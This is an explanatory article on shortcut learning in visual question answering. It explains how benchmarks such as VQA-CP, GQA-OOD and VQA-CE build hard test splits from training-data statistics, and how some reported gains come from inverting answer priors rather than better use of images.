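# Evaluation splits built from training-data statistics: what they reveal about shortcut reliance

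## What is a shortcut, and why can an ordinary test set miss it?

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task's designers want to test. A model that relies on one can score well on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with known answers) but fail when the pattern no longer holds. Researchers look for shortcuts by counting how often items such as an answer, a pair of words or a person's name occur in the training data. They then compare a model's accuracy on test items where the counts favour the right answer with its accuracy on items where they do not.

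*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its current sense, defining shortcuts as decision rules that succeed on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses cows on a beach, because it relies on grass as its evidence for "cow". *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists many other names for the same problem, including spurious correlation, co-occurrence bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching its questioners' faces.

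*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) includes the question "What colour is this rose?" Suppose a test set contains this question for 100 different photographs, and the right answers are 80 red, 10 white, 6 yellow and 4 blue. A program that ignores the photographs and always answers "red" scores 80% overall but 0% on the 20 roses of other colours.

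### A pattern in the data and a habit in the model

A shortcut needs both a pattern in the data and a model that uses it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious correlation as a link in the data between the answer and a feature irrelevant to the task. It calls this a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on that link. The 80 red roses are therefore a fact about the dataset. Counting the answers cannot show that any particular model has a shortcut, however lopsided they are.

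The survey also divides spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds, for example, and roses tend to be red. Others come from how the data was gathered, for example, if every waterbird photograph in a collection carries the photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does.

Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on the purpose. Someone who has to guess the colour of an unseen rose should say red. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed how researchers use the word "spurious" and found that very few relied on the statistical definition, a correlation without causation. Researchers objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, that failed on new data, that a human would not have used, or that did harm. One of these objections can apply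 to a correlation when the others do not. "Roses are red" holds up reasonably well on new photographs, and people use it too. It is a shortcut only because the designer of a visual test wants the model to answer from the image.

### Why a random split rewards the shortcut

Many benchmarks start as one collection of items, which is randomly split into a training set and a test set. This guards against memorisation, since the model has not seen the test items, but not against shortcuts, since both sets contain roughly the same patterns. If red is the answer to 80% of the rose questions in the whole collection, it will be the answer to about 80% of them in each set.

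*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) gives the formal version. Let Q stand for the question, V for the image, A for the answer and S for the part of the collection an item lands in. Under a random split S is independent of the other three, so

P(A | Q, V, S = train) ≈ P(A | Q, V, S = test).

Any regularity that helps in training, relevant or not, therefore helps about equally in the test.

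Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three also work on a test set with the same layout, so you can't tell from a high score there which one the network uses. When the researchers tested it on pictures where position was no longer linked to category, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to go by position.

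The rose numbers are invented, but real datasets can be lopsided too. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "what sport is" in VQA v1, an early set of human-written questions about photographs. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that answered "2" to most "how many" questions, whatever the objects were, and attributes this partly to random splits. To address the problem, it introduces VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test.

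Random splits overstate model performance in language tasks too. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with fresh samples of similar text on seven tasks. In one, a classifier had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. It made 81% fewer errors than random guessing under a random split, but 45% fewer on sentences from a different collection of books. That drop does not identify a shortcut, because the new books may differ from the old ones in many ways. To link a drop to a particular pattern, a designer first has to count how often the pattern occurs in the training data.

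### What designers count

The simplest statistic is raw frequency, the number of training items that contain a given word, object or answer. It is often too coarse, because an answer such as "red" may be only moderately common across a whole dataset and still dominate the questions about roses. Designers therefore also count how often each answer occurs within a question group, a set of questions of the same kind about the same thing. Kervadec and colleagues point out that red is the expected colour in the rose group but rare in the violet group.

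Once we choose what to count, the common cases form the head and the rare ones form the tail. Kervadec and colleagues chose to put an answer in the tail if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count per answer in its group. The rose group has four answers and 100 questions, so the average is 25 and the cut-off is 30. Red is therefore in the head, and white, yellow and blue are in the tail. With a multiplier of 0.3, the cut-off would be 7.5 and white would move to the head.

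Co-occurrence is how often two things appear together in the same training item, though what counts as "together" varies. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) counted pairs of words within the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. *Using Web Co-occurrence Statistics for Improving Image Categorization* (2013) counted them within stretches of 20 consecutive words in a few billion web documents.

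Raw pair counts have a flaw: two words may seldom meet simply because each is rare. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Church and Hanks (1990) helped bring into the study of language with *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, corrects for this by comparing the pair's actual frequency with the frequency it would have if the two words were independent:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

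Suppose that out of 10,000 captions, 200 mention a keyboard, 250 mention a mouse and 100 mention both. The separate probabilities are 0.02 and 0.025. If the words were independent, the share of captions with both would be 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.0005, or 5 captions. The actual count is 20 times as high, so the PMI is log₂(20), about 4.3. If only one caption contained both words, the ratio would be 0.2 and the PMI about −2.3. A PMI of zero means that the pair is exactly as common as chance predicts. In the web counts of 2013, keyboard and monitor had a higher PMI than keyboard and street, as expected.

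PMI gives rare events higher scores than it should, as *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (2012) describes. If two words each occur once in the 10,000 captions, and happen to share a caption, their PMI is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3. That is far above the PMI of keyboard and mouse, though it rests on a single caption. The usual precaution is a minimum count. Qu and Xie kept only words that occurred more than 10,000 times, which left 21,718, and the 2013 study discarded pairs with fewer than a million joint appearances. Even with this precaution, a count of the word "mouse" mixes the animal with the computer accessory, and a caption may leave out half of what its picture shows.

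For people, places and other named entities, designers more often use popularity, meaning how well known the entity is, usually estimated from page views, links or mentions. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, scaled Wikipedia page views to a score between 0 and 1. Page views measure human interest, not how often a name appears in a model's training data, so they checked the score against signs of familiarity inside 22 language models. The average rank correlation was 0.70, which is high enough to separate famous entities from obscure ones, though individual entities can easily be misranked. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that popularity strongly predicted which facts a model could recall. It also found the habit from the rose example in plain text, where models often defaulted to "red" when asked about an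 object's colour.

### Three ways to build a split

A designer can use the counts to build the easy and hard sets by redistributing items between the training and test sets, sorting an existing test set, or writing new items.

| Method | What happens to the roses | What stays fixed | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribute | Most red roses go into training, most others into the test | The overall pool of questions and photographs | Required |
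| Sort | The 80 red roses and the 20 others get separate scores | Training data, model and test items | Not required |
| Write new items | The designer makes new pictures, such as one photograph with its petals recoloured | Training data and model, and often most of the item | Not required |

Redistribution gives the designer the most control because it determines both the training data and the test data. However, it requires retraining every model. That is practical for a dataset of a few hundred thousand questions, but an outside researcher cannot redistribute the pretraining corpus of a large commercial model, the text or captioned images on which it first trained. Retraining also makes scores harder to compare. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* points out that researchers who used VQA-CP usually took their "ordinary" score from a second copy of the model, trained on differently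 balanced data.

Sorting avoids this because one model produces both scores in a single run. GQA-OOD, Kervadec and colleagues' benchmark, works this way. But the designer is limited to the existing items. Tail photographs may differ from head photographs in ways unrelated to frequency, and there may be very few of them. With only four blue roses, one answer changes the accuracy on blue by 25 percentage points.

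Creating new test items allows a closer match between the items being compared. Qu and Xie took ordinary photographs and pasted a small picture of a second object onto each, choosing the object by its PMI with the main one. Abdallah and colleagues kept each question and its right answer but replaced the wrong options with more or less famous ones. However, changing one property can also change others. Gemma-2-9B, one of the models Abdallah and colleagues tested, scored 29.3% on one set of questions with random wrong options and 33.6% with the most famous ones. Their explanation is that a world-famous name with little bearing on the question can be easier to rule out than an obscure but plausible one.

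### The split gap and the prior-only baseline

The usual summary is the split gap, which is accuracy on the easy or common split minus accuracy on the hard or rare split. It can distinguish models that have the same overall accuracy. In the rose example, overall accuracy is 0.8 times head accuracy plus 0.2 times tail accuracy. The program that always answers "red" gets 100% on the head and 0% on the tail. A second model might get 95% and 20%, and a third 80% on both. All three score 80% overall, but their split gaps are 100, 75 and 0 points.

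To judge such figures, we need to know how well the shortcut scores on its own. A prior-only baseline, such as "always red", is a predictor that uses only part of the input or only the training counts. Agrawal and colleagues tested a similar rule on VQA v2, the successor to VQA v1, giving the most common training answer for each type of question. It scored 32% overall and 64% on yes/no questions without using the images.

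A stronger version gives a capable model the question without the picture. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark of questions about images, without seeing the images. They attributed this mostly to knowledge from pretraining, because a smaller text-only model gained little from training on part of the test's own questions and answers. So a high baseline can reflect lopsided answers in the benchmark or general knowledge in the model. In either case, it shows what score is possible without the images, but another model with the same score may still have used them.

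A model's wrong answers can help show why it failed. A model that relies on the colour prior should call a blue rose red, while one that perceives colour poorly might call it white or purple. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this idea to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. Its hard tests pair each instruction with a visual cue that accompanied a different task in training. Besides successes, it reports a shortcut rate, the share of all hard trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction.

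Most split results come without such a breakdown, so the gap could have several causes. Take the model that scores 95% on red roses and 20% on the rest. It may be answering "red" by default. The other roses may be harder to see, in poorer light or half hidden, so that even a model without this shortcut would do worse on them. Or the model may lack the knowledge, as when a question concerns a person about whom it learned almost nothing. The central question about these splits is how much of a gap each cause explains, and it is harder to answer if the supposedly rare items were already in the training data.

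## What happens when common answers change between training and test?

Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP so that answers common in training would be poor guesses in the test. CP stands for "changing priors", where a prior is the answer you would expect before seeing the picture. They posted two versions in 2017, made from VQA v1 and VQA v2. Version 2, the more widely used, has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. The models they tested, from around 2016, are now outdated, but VQA-CP became the standard test of language shortcuts in visual question answering.

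### How the algorithm divides the questions

Agrawal and colleagues merged the original training and validation sets, leaving out the test set because its answers are not public. They then grouped the questions by answer and question type. There are 65 question types, each defined by a question's opening words, such as "what colour is the". "What colour is the dog?" and "What colour is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but to different groups if the dog is black and the plate is white.

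The algorithm assigns whole groups to training or test. It is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available choice at each step and never goes back:

1. Take the next group. Unless it is already in training, put it in the test set.
2. List the words in the test groups' question types and answers that no training group contains yet.
3. Among the unassigned groups, find the one that covers the most words on this list, and put it in training.
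4. Repeat until the test set holds about a third of the data, then put all remaining groups in training.

Suppose the first group, "what colour is the" with the answer "red", goes into the test set. Its words need to appear in training too. The group "what colour are the" with the answer "red" contains nearly all of them, so it goes into training. A model can then learn "red" from questions about red shoes, but "red" is never the agreed answer to a training question that begins "what colour is the". In version 2, the training questions contained 99% of the distinct words in the test questions, not counting words such as "is" and "the", so unfamiliar vocabulary explains little of any failure.

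Nearly all the test photographs in VQA-CP v2 must also appear in its training set, with other questions. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, count about 123,000 photographs in the training and validation sets of VQA v2, and VQA-CP v2 uses about 121,000 of them in training and 98,000 in the test. This overlap suited the designers, who wanted to change the answers without changing the kind of picture.

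In version 2, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. For colour questions, "white" and "black" are common answers in training, but "red" is the most common in the test. The change is most severe for yes/no questions, which have only two main answers. In version 1, the usual answer to questions that begin "is there a" is "no" in training, but the right answer in the test is "yes".

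Agrawal and colleagues considered this a fair demand. A model that answers from the picture should recognise black even if most training answers were "white". But if the answer to "is there a" questions was almost always "no" in training, those questions do little to teach the model that the picture matters. It has to learn this from other question types and apply it to these, which is harder than not defaulting to a common answer.

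### How far the scores fell

The first results covered two prior-only baselines and four models that use images. The baselines were the most-common-answer rule and a neural network that is given only the question.

| Predictor | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 32.06% | 8.76% | 23.30 |
| Question-only network | 43.01% | 15.95% | 27.06 |
| Simple network with image | 51.61% | 19.73% | 31.88 |
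| Neural Module Networks | 51.62% | 27.47% | 24.15 |
| SAN | 52.02% | 24.96% | 27.06 |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% | 23.38 |

Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) uses the question to pick out relevant parts of the image in several steps. Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (MCB) won the 2016 Visual Question Answering (VQA) Challenge.

The first baseline scores 8.76% on VQA-CP. In principle it should score zero, because its answer never matches a test group. But the ten people who answered each question didn't always agree, and an answer earns full credit if at least three of them gave it.

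Each row compares two copies of a model, one trained on VQA v2 and tested on its validation questions, and the other trained and tested on VQA-CP. The training sets are almost the same size, so a shortage of data does not explain the drop. But the copies differ in both their training data and their test questions.

The table does not support the claim in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, that drops on VQA-CP directly reveal the extent of shortcut learning. The most-common-answer baseline relies entirely on the shortcut, yet it has the smallest drop because its original score was the lowest. As a share of the original score, its loss is the largest, at 73% against 39% for MCB. The ranking of predictors by apparent reliance thus depends on whether we use the absolute or the relative drop.

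The yes/no scores are better evidence. SAN scored 38.35% on these questions and MCB 41.01%, while a coin flip would get at least half right. A model that merely failed to interpret the images should score about the same as a coin flip. To score well below that, a model has to consistently favor the wrong answer, as it would if it repeated the most common training answers.

Agrawal and colleagues also proposed a model, GVQA, that separates recognising what is in the picture from working out what kind of answer the question needs, such as a colour. The recognition part doesn't receive the opening words of the question. GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, about six points more than SAN, the model it builds on. Most of the improvement came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose to 57.99%. Accuracy on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number rose by only 0.4 points.

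### Guessing the opposite

Many researchers then designed methods to raise scores on VQA-CP. In 2020, Teney and colleagues showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that much of the apparent progress could come from exploiting how the dataset was made. They presented this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

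The weakness is that the training and test answers are roughly inverse to each other. If "no" is common in training for one question type, "yes" is probably common in the test. Teney and colleagues built a guesser that uses only this fact. Let n(t, a) be the number of times that answer a occurs with question type t in training. An ordinary guesser picks each answer with a probability proportional to n(t, a). The inverted guesser uses

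P(a | t) ∝ 1 / n(t, a).

If the training data has 900 "no" answers and 100 "yes" answers, the ordinary guesser outputs "yes" 10% of the time and the inverted guesser outputs it 90% of the time. The researchers removed very rare answers, which would otherwise have received extremely high probabilities.

They also took UpDn (short for "bottom-up top-down"), a standard attention model of the period, and masked its top answer so that it always gave its second choice. A third method added copies of the training questions, paired with randomly chosen photographs, to UpDn's training data and penalised the model for favouring the original right answer on those copies.

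| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall | Overall, held-out training items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 38.82% | 64.73% |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 40.61% | 30.90% |
| Inverted guessing | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% | 24.35% |
| UpDn, strong random-image penalty | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 55.37% | 54.24% |

The first four score columns are for the VQA-CP v2 test. The last is for 8,000 items that the researchers held out from the VQA-CP training data, so the common answers are the same as in training.

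The inverted guesser uses only the first few words of the question, without the picture. It still beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, where the best scores were 72.78% and 31.12%. Its overall score was slightly higher than GVQA's, although it got almost none of the "other" questions right.

Masking the top answer produced a similar reversal. It nearly doubled yes/no accuracy on the hard test, but on the held-out items it cut accuracy from 79.45% to 44.12%. The model had not become any better at seeing. For a yes/no question, the second choice is usually just the opposite answer, and the split rewards that. (The scores before and after masking can add up to more than 100% because some questions have enough disagreement for both "yes" and "no" to earn credit.)

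### Tuning on the test and retraining on another dataset

Researchers could invert the answers without intending to. VQA-CP has no validation set, the separate data researchers normally use to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training, so many used the test set instead. Any setting that happened to push a model away from the common training answers then looked like an improvement, and they kept it.

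Tuning on the test set inflates scores on any benchmark, but the danger is greater with VQA-CP. The settings that suit its test set can be very different from those that suit its training data, whereas with a random split the same settings usually suit both. The test set is supposed to represent a change that the model's designers do not know about in advance, and tuning on it gives them that knowledge.

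A check on ordinary data should have exposed the problem, but researchers usually ran it on a second copy of their model, retrained on VQA v2. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022), which introduced another benchmark for visual question answering, explains that they had to retrain because the VQA-CP v2 training set overlaps with the VQA v2 validation set, so a model trained on the first cannot be fairly tested on the second.

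However, VQA v2 has more balanced answers. Most of its questions come with two similar pictures that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally likely. A method that works by reversing a lopsided distribution has little to reverse there, and does little harm. For example, the strong random-image penalty lowered UpDn's score by 10.5 points on the held-out VQA-CP items, but by only 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2.

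Teney and colleagues did not recommend abandoning the benchmark. They proposed several changes:

- Hold out 8,000 random training items and test the same trained model on these and on the hard test.
- Concentrate on the "other" questions, which have so many possible answers that guessing rarely works.
- Tune the baselines as carefully as the new method, and average small improvements over several training runs.
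- In future datasets, provide several splits with different kinds and degrees of change.

Some progress remained under the stricter comparison. Three published methods, trained and tested only on "other" questions, improved on their baselines by 1.4 to 4.7 points on the hard test. On the held-out items, two of them improved slightly and the third lost less than a point. The gains on the hard test are small compared with the 40-point jumps on yes/no questions, but they are much more likely to reflect better use of the pictures.

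### Pointing a model at the wrong part of the picture

Some methods tried to counter the shortcut by training models to rely more on the relevant parts of an image. Two of them, HINT and SCR, used human annotations to identify those parts for each question, then trained UpDn to base its answers more on them. Both raised UpDn's score on VQA-CP v2 by eight to ten points, which seemed to show that the model was now using the image properly.

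*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this explanation by supplying bad annotations. One experiment reversed the human importance scores, so that training directed the model to the irrelevant parts. Another used random scores. UpDn alone scored 40.1%. HINT reached 48.2% with relevant cues, 48.0% with irrelevant ones and 48.1% with random ones. SCR reached 49.1%, 49.2% and 49.1% respectively. Drawing new random scores on every pass through the data made no difference either.

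Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% for UpDn to between about 70% and 76% for the HINT and SCR variants. Shrestha and colleagues concluded from this drop that the extra training made the model fit the training answers less closely, which was enough to improve accuracy on a test with different common answers. They then obtained the same effect without any visual cues by adding a penalty, for a fixed 1% of the training items, that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. This model reached 48.9% on the test.

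The experiment weakens the case that a higher VQA-CP score means a model is using the image better, but it does not show that teaching models where to look is useless. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that the image features given to such models often lack the object the question asks about. Training cannot direct a model to something missing from its input. When they corrected for this, the methods worked much better.

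### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use VQA-CP. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes its two versions as the main benchmarks for studying bias in this task. Zhao and Jiang (2026) used VQA-CP in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* to evaluate a new training method, again on top of UpDn. Their method raised the overall score on version 2 from 39.94% to 61.94%.

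The gains again came mostly from yes/no and number questions. Yes/no accuracy rose from 42.46% to 89.19% and number accuracy from 11.93% to 52.63%, but accuracy on "other" questions rose only from 45.09% to 50.21%. On VQA v2, the method scored about five points lower than plain UpDn. Zhao and Jiang report this drop and remark that many papers leave such drops out. Two of the three 2025 methods they compare against have no VQA v2 score. Ma and colleagues also found that methods that do well on VQA-CP can score below their own baselines on GQA-OOD.

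Zhao and Jiang offer a reason to treat number questions separately. In the models they examined, certain internal features grow stronger as the number of objects in the picture increases. Because "2" is so common in the VQA-CP training data, UpDn's features for "2" became too strong and interfered with those for "1". The model may therefore answer "2" even when it is using the picture. Their experiments fit this account. The score on number questions was 21.55% when they corrected for a bias that a question-only network could detect, and 47.65% when they handled counting with a network that also received the image. A wrong "2" on VQA-CP is therefore weaker evidence that the model ignored the image than it first appears.

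Pretraining on captioned images did not by itself remove the drop. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, on the question-answering data. The drop from VQA v2 to VQA-CP was 22 to 26 points, similar to that of the 2016 models. The best version of ALBEF, pretrained on 14 million images, fell from 72.1% to 49.6%. Ma and colleagues found a similar drop for BLIP, a later model, from 78.25% to 50.71%.

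All these models were trained on VQA-CP's lopsided training set before being tested. A general model that learned from web data and answers the questions directly skips this step, so the contrast between the training and test sets no longer applies. "Yes" after "is there a" is rare in the VQA-CP training set, but there is no reason to think it is rare on the web. For such a model, the VQA-CP test is just a large set of questions about everyday photographs, some of which it may have seen in pretraining. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues note that it is hard even to define an unfamiliar distribution for models with so much pretraining data. Zhao and Jiang exclude such models for a related reason, arguing that massive data reduces the imbalance.

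Language priors can still mislead these models, but detecting them requires a different test. For *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 questions and used image generators to make three pictures for each. One picture fits the expected answer and the other two contradict it, for example by showing a football shaped like a ring. People answered correctly about 98% of the time, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did so 66.17% of the time. Each question follows a statement that hints at the expected answer, so some of the errors may come from that hint rather than pretraining. Luo and colleagues also chose the expected answers by human judgement, without counting how often those answers occur in any model's training data.

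## Can a hard subset be cut from an existing test set?

Sorting an existing test set into easy and hard questions avoids the retraining that VQA-CP requires. Three benchmarks do this for visual question answering. GQA-OOD separates common answers from rare ones, VQA-CE collects questions on which simple rules fail, and VQA-VS has a separate hard set for each of nine possible shortcuts. Models score much lower on the hard questions in all three, and methods that raise scores on VQA-CP mostly don't improve performance on these questions.

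### GQA-OOD: rare answers within a question group

Kervadec and colleagues made GQA-OOD ("out of distribution") from GQA, a dataset of about 1.7 million questions about photographs. A program generated the questions from scene graphs, which list each picture's objects, their attributes, such as colour, and the relations between them. GQA therefore comes with narrower question groups than VQA-CP's question types. These "local groups" depend on what a question is about as well as its wording, so questions about roses and questions about violets go in separate groups. The validation set has about 132,000 questions in 37,000 local groups.

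If a group's answers are already evenly spread, there is no common answer to exploit. The researchers therefore measured how lopsided each group is, using normalised entropy. For a group with d different answers, where answer i makes up a share pᵢ of the questions, this is

ē = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d.

Normalized entropy is 1 when all the answers are equally common and approaches 0 as one answer's share approaches 100%. Only groups below 0.9 are kept. For the 100 roses, with shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, the result is 0.706 / 1.386, or about 0.51, so the group stays. A yes/no group split 70 to 30 also stays, at 0.88, but one split 65 to 35 is dropped, at 0.93.

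The tail rule, with its multiplier of 1.2, then divides each remaining group, which puts red roses in the head and the other colours in the tail. Across the whole validation set, the two rules leave 33,882 head and 17,163 tail questions. The main comparison of models uses a smaller test set, with 1,733 head and 1,063 tail questions.

| Predictor | Head | Tail | Gap in points | Gap as a share of tail accuracy |
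|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer | 24.1% | 17.8% | 6.3 | 35.4% |
| Question-only network | 34.8% | 24.0% | 10.8 | 45.0% |
| UpDn | 49.1% | 42.1% | 7.0 | 16.6% |
| BAN4 | 51.9% | 47.2% | 4.7 | 9.9% |
| MCAN | 53.4% | 46.5% | 6.9 | 14.8% |
| MMN | 55.5% | 48.0% | 7.5 | 15.6% |
| LXMERT | 57.7% | 49.8% | 7.9 | 15.9% |

LXMERT, pretrained on about 9 million image-text pairs, is the most accurate on both subsets, but it also has the largest gap in points of any model that uses the image. The most-common-answer rule relies entirely on the shortcut, yet its gap is smaller than LXMERT's because its head accuracy is so low. As on VQA-CP, the ranking depends on whether we compare absolute or relative gaps.

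The test set is also small. If we treat the questions as independent, the 95% margin of error on LXMERT's 7.9-point gap is about 3.8 points. The true margin is probably wider, since the questions share only 388 photographs. The test set is still large enough to establish a gap, but not to reliably distinguish models whose gaps differ slightly.

To check that tail accuracy responds to bias in the training data, Kervadec and colleagues trained two versions of UpDn. They trained one on GQA's standard training set, which GQA's designers had balanced to reduce lopsided answers, and the other on the raw, more lopsided questions. The raw set was ten times as large, so they divided it into ten parts and averaged the results.

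The two versions had almost the same overall accuracy, 60.7% for the balanced data and 59.8% for the raw data, a relative loss of 1.4%. On the tail the relative loss was 7.7%, and it grew as the researchers lowered the multiplier in the tail rule to leave only rarer answers. On the rarest, accuracy fell from 24.6% to 18.3%, a relative loss of 25.7%. The difference in training is thus much clearer in tail accuracy than in overall accuracy. But lopsided data both strengthens the common answer as a shortcut and gives the model fewer examples from which to learn the rare ones.

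### What happens when the model has perfect vision?

Tail accuracy treats all wrong answers the same, so Kervadec and colleagues also measured head/tail confusion, the share of tail questions that a model answers with a head answer. For LXMERT, this was 25% under the standard rule and 42% when they lowered the multiplier to 0.3, which limits the tail to rarer answers.

For a test question about what a man is on, the right answer is "bridge", but UpDn answered "bike" and the question-only network answered "skateboard". For another, about which kind of clothing is white, the right answer is "glove", but LXMERT and UpDn both answered "coat". The second error could come from a bias learned in training, but a glove is also small and easy to miss.

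The researchers tested this second possibility with a small version of LXMERT's architecture that does not have to recognise anything. It receives the correct list of objects, with their attributes and relations, from GQA's annotations instead of features extracted from the photograph. Its accuracy and head/tail confusion hardly changed as the answers became rarer. The ordinary models, by contrast, were about 30 points less accurate on the rarest answers than they were overall.

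So lopsided training answers produce a large drop only when the model's information about the picture is poor. Suppose, for example, that a blurred view of a blue rose makes blue ten times as likely as red, judging by the image alone. If red is 20 times as common as blue in the rose group, red is still twice as likely overall, and "red" is the better guess. If the view is clear enough to favour blue by more than 20 to 1, "blue" is the better guess.

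On this account, a model relies on common answers most when its visual recognition is poor, so both causes can explain the same error. A head answer to a tail question is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the image. The model may have used the image but extracted too little information from it to outweigh the common answer's higher prior probability.

The perfect-vision model is a limited guide to ordinary ones because GQA's questions were generated from the same scene graphs that it receives as input. The answer is often a label in that input, which makes the task closer to a table lookup, where a shortcut offers little advantage. The result also does not show whether objects with rare answers are harder for anyone to see or whether the object detector is worse at them because it had fewer examples to learn from. Still, better vision is probably not the whole remedy. The researchers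 report that starting LXMERT's training from the perfect-vision model's weights improved its tail accuracy, which suggests that some of what that model learned about answering questions was useful with imperfect vision too.

### VQA-CE: questions on which simple rules fail

GQA-OOD tests only for shortcuts from the question to the answer. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcuts that combine the question with the image. If a question in VQA v2 contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is almost always "tennis". A model that follows this rule uses the image, so a question-only baseline would not reveal the shortcut. But the rule fails when someone holding a racket stands in front of a soccer pitch and the question is about the field in the background.

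They found such rules automatically in the VQA v2 training set:

1. Run an object detector on each picture. Then reduce each training item to a list of the question's words, the detected objects and the answer, ignoring word order and the positions of objects.
2. Find combinations of words, objects and an answer that occur together in at least about eight training items.
3. Turn each combination into a rule. The words and objects become the condition and the answer becomes the prediction.
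4. Calculate the rule's support, the number of training items that meet its condition, and its confidence, the share of those items for which its answer is right.
5. Discard rules with a confidence below 30%. If several rules have the same condition, keep only the one with the highest confidence. Also discard a rule if a shorter version of it gives the same answer with higher confidence.

The tennis rule has a support of 667 and a confidence of 98%. The procedure produced about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combine words with objects. The number is so large because many rules overlap. For example, one giraffe picture can meet the conditions of several rules that differ by a single word.

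The researchers then applied the rules to the 214,354 questions in the VQA v2 validation set. The counterexamples are the 63,298 questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer, and the easy set is the 147,681 for which at least one matching rule is right. The remaining 3,375 match no rule and belong to neither set.

They also combined the selected rules into a classifier, which serves as a prior-only baseline. All the rules that match a question vote, weighted by their confidence.

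| Predictor | Overall | Easy | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 42.26% | 61.13% | 0.00% |
| Image-only network | 23.70% | 33.58% | 1.58% |
| Question-only network | 44.12% | 58.61% | 11.59% |
| SAN | 55.61% | 68.45% | 26.64% |
| UpDn | 63.52% | 76.69% | 33.91% |
| BLOCK | 63.89% | 77.65% | 32.91% |
| ViLBERT | 67.77% | 80.50% | 39.24% |

The rule classifier scores zero on the counterexamples by design. It scores 61.13% on the easy set using only crude matching, and its overall score is close to that of the question-only network. Many of these shortcuts still work on VQA-CP, where the classifier scores over 22%, not far below SAN's 24.96%.

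The subsets can also distinguish models with similar overall scores. BLOCK beats UpDn by 0.37 points overall, but the improvement comes from the easy set, and BLOCK is a point worse on the counterexamples.

UpDn's gap of almost 43 points is much larger than its 7 points on GQA-OOD, but not all of it should be attributed to the rules. Yes/no questions, which are easier to get right by luck, are less common among the counterexamples. The hard set also includes the rarest answers. An answer that occurs in too few training items can never become a rule's prediction, so any question with that answer counts as a counterexample if it matches a rule. Such a question may be hard because the answer was rare in training, even if the model isn't relying on a rule.

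Individual rules offer more direct evidence. Dancette and colleagues looked for rules whose answers a model always gives, even when they are wrong. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the picture contains a skateboard. It applies to 31 validation questions and is wrong on four. UpDn and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" all 31 times, whereas the question-only network never did. A model that just recognized images poorly would be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the rule every time. However, the researchers picked these rules from a very large number because they matched the models' answers, and several apply to fewer than ten questions. The rules illustrate the shortcut well, but they don't show how often models use it.

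### VQA-VS: one hard set for each shortcut

A model that stops relying on one shortcut may switch to another, and a single hard set might miss this. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* therefore introduced VQA-VS ("varying shortcuts"), which has nine hard sets. Four are based on the question (its type, its keyword, a pair of keywords, and the type with the keyword), two on the image (its key object and a pair of objects), and three on combinations of question and image elements.

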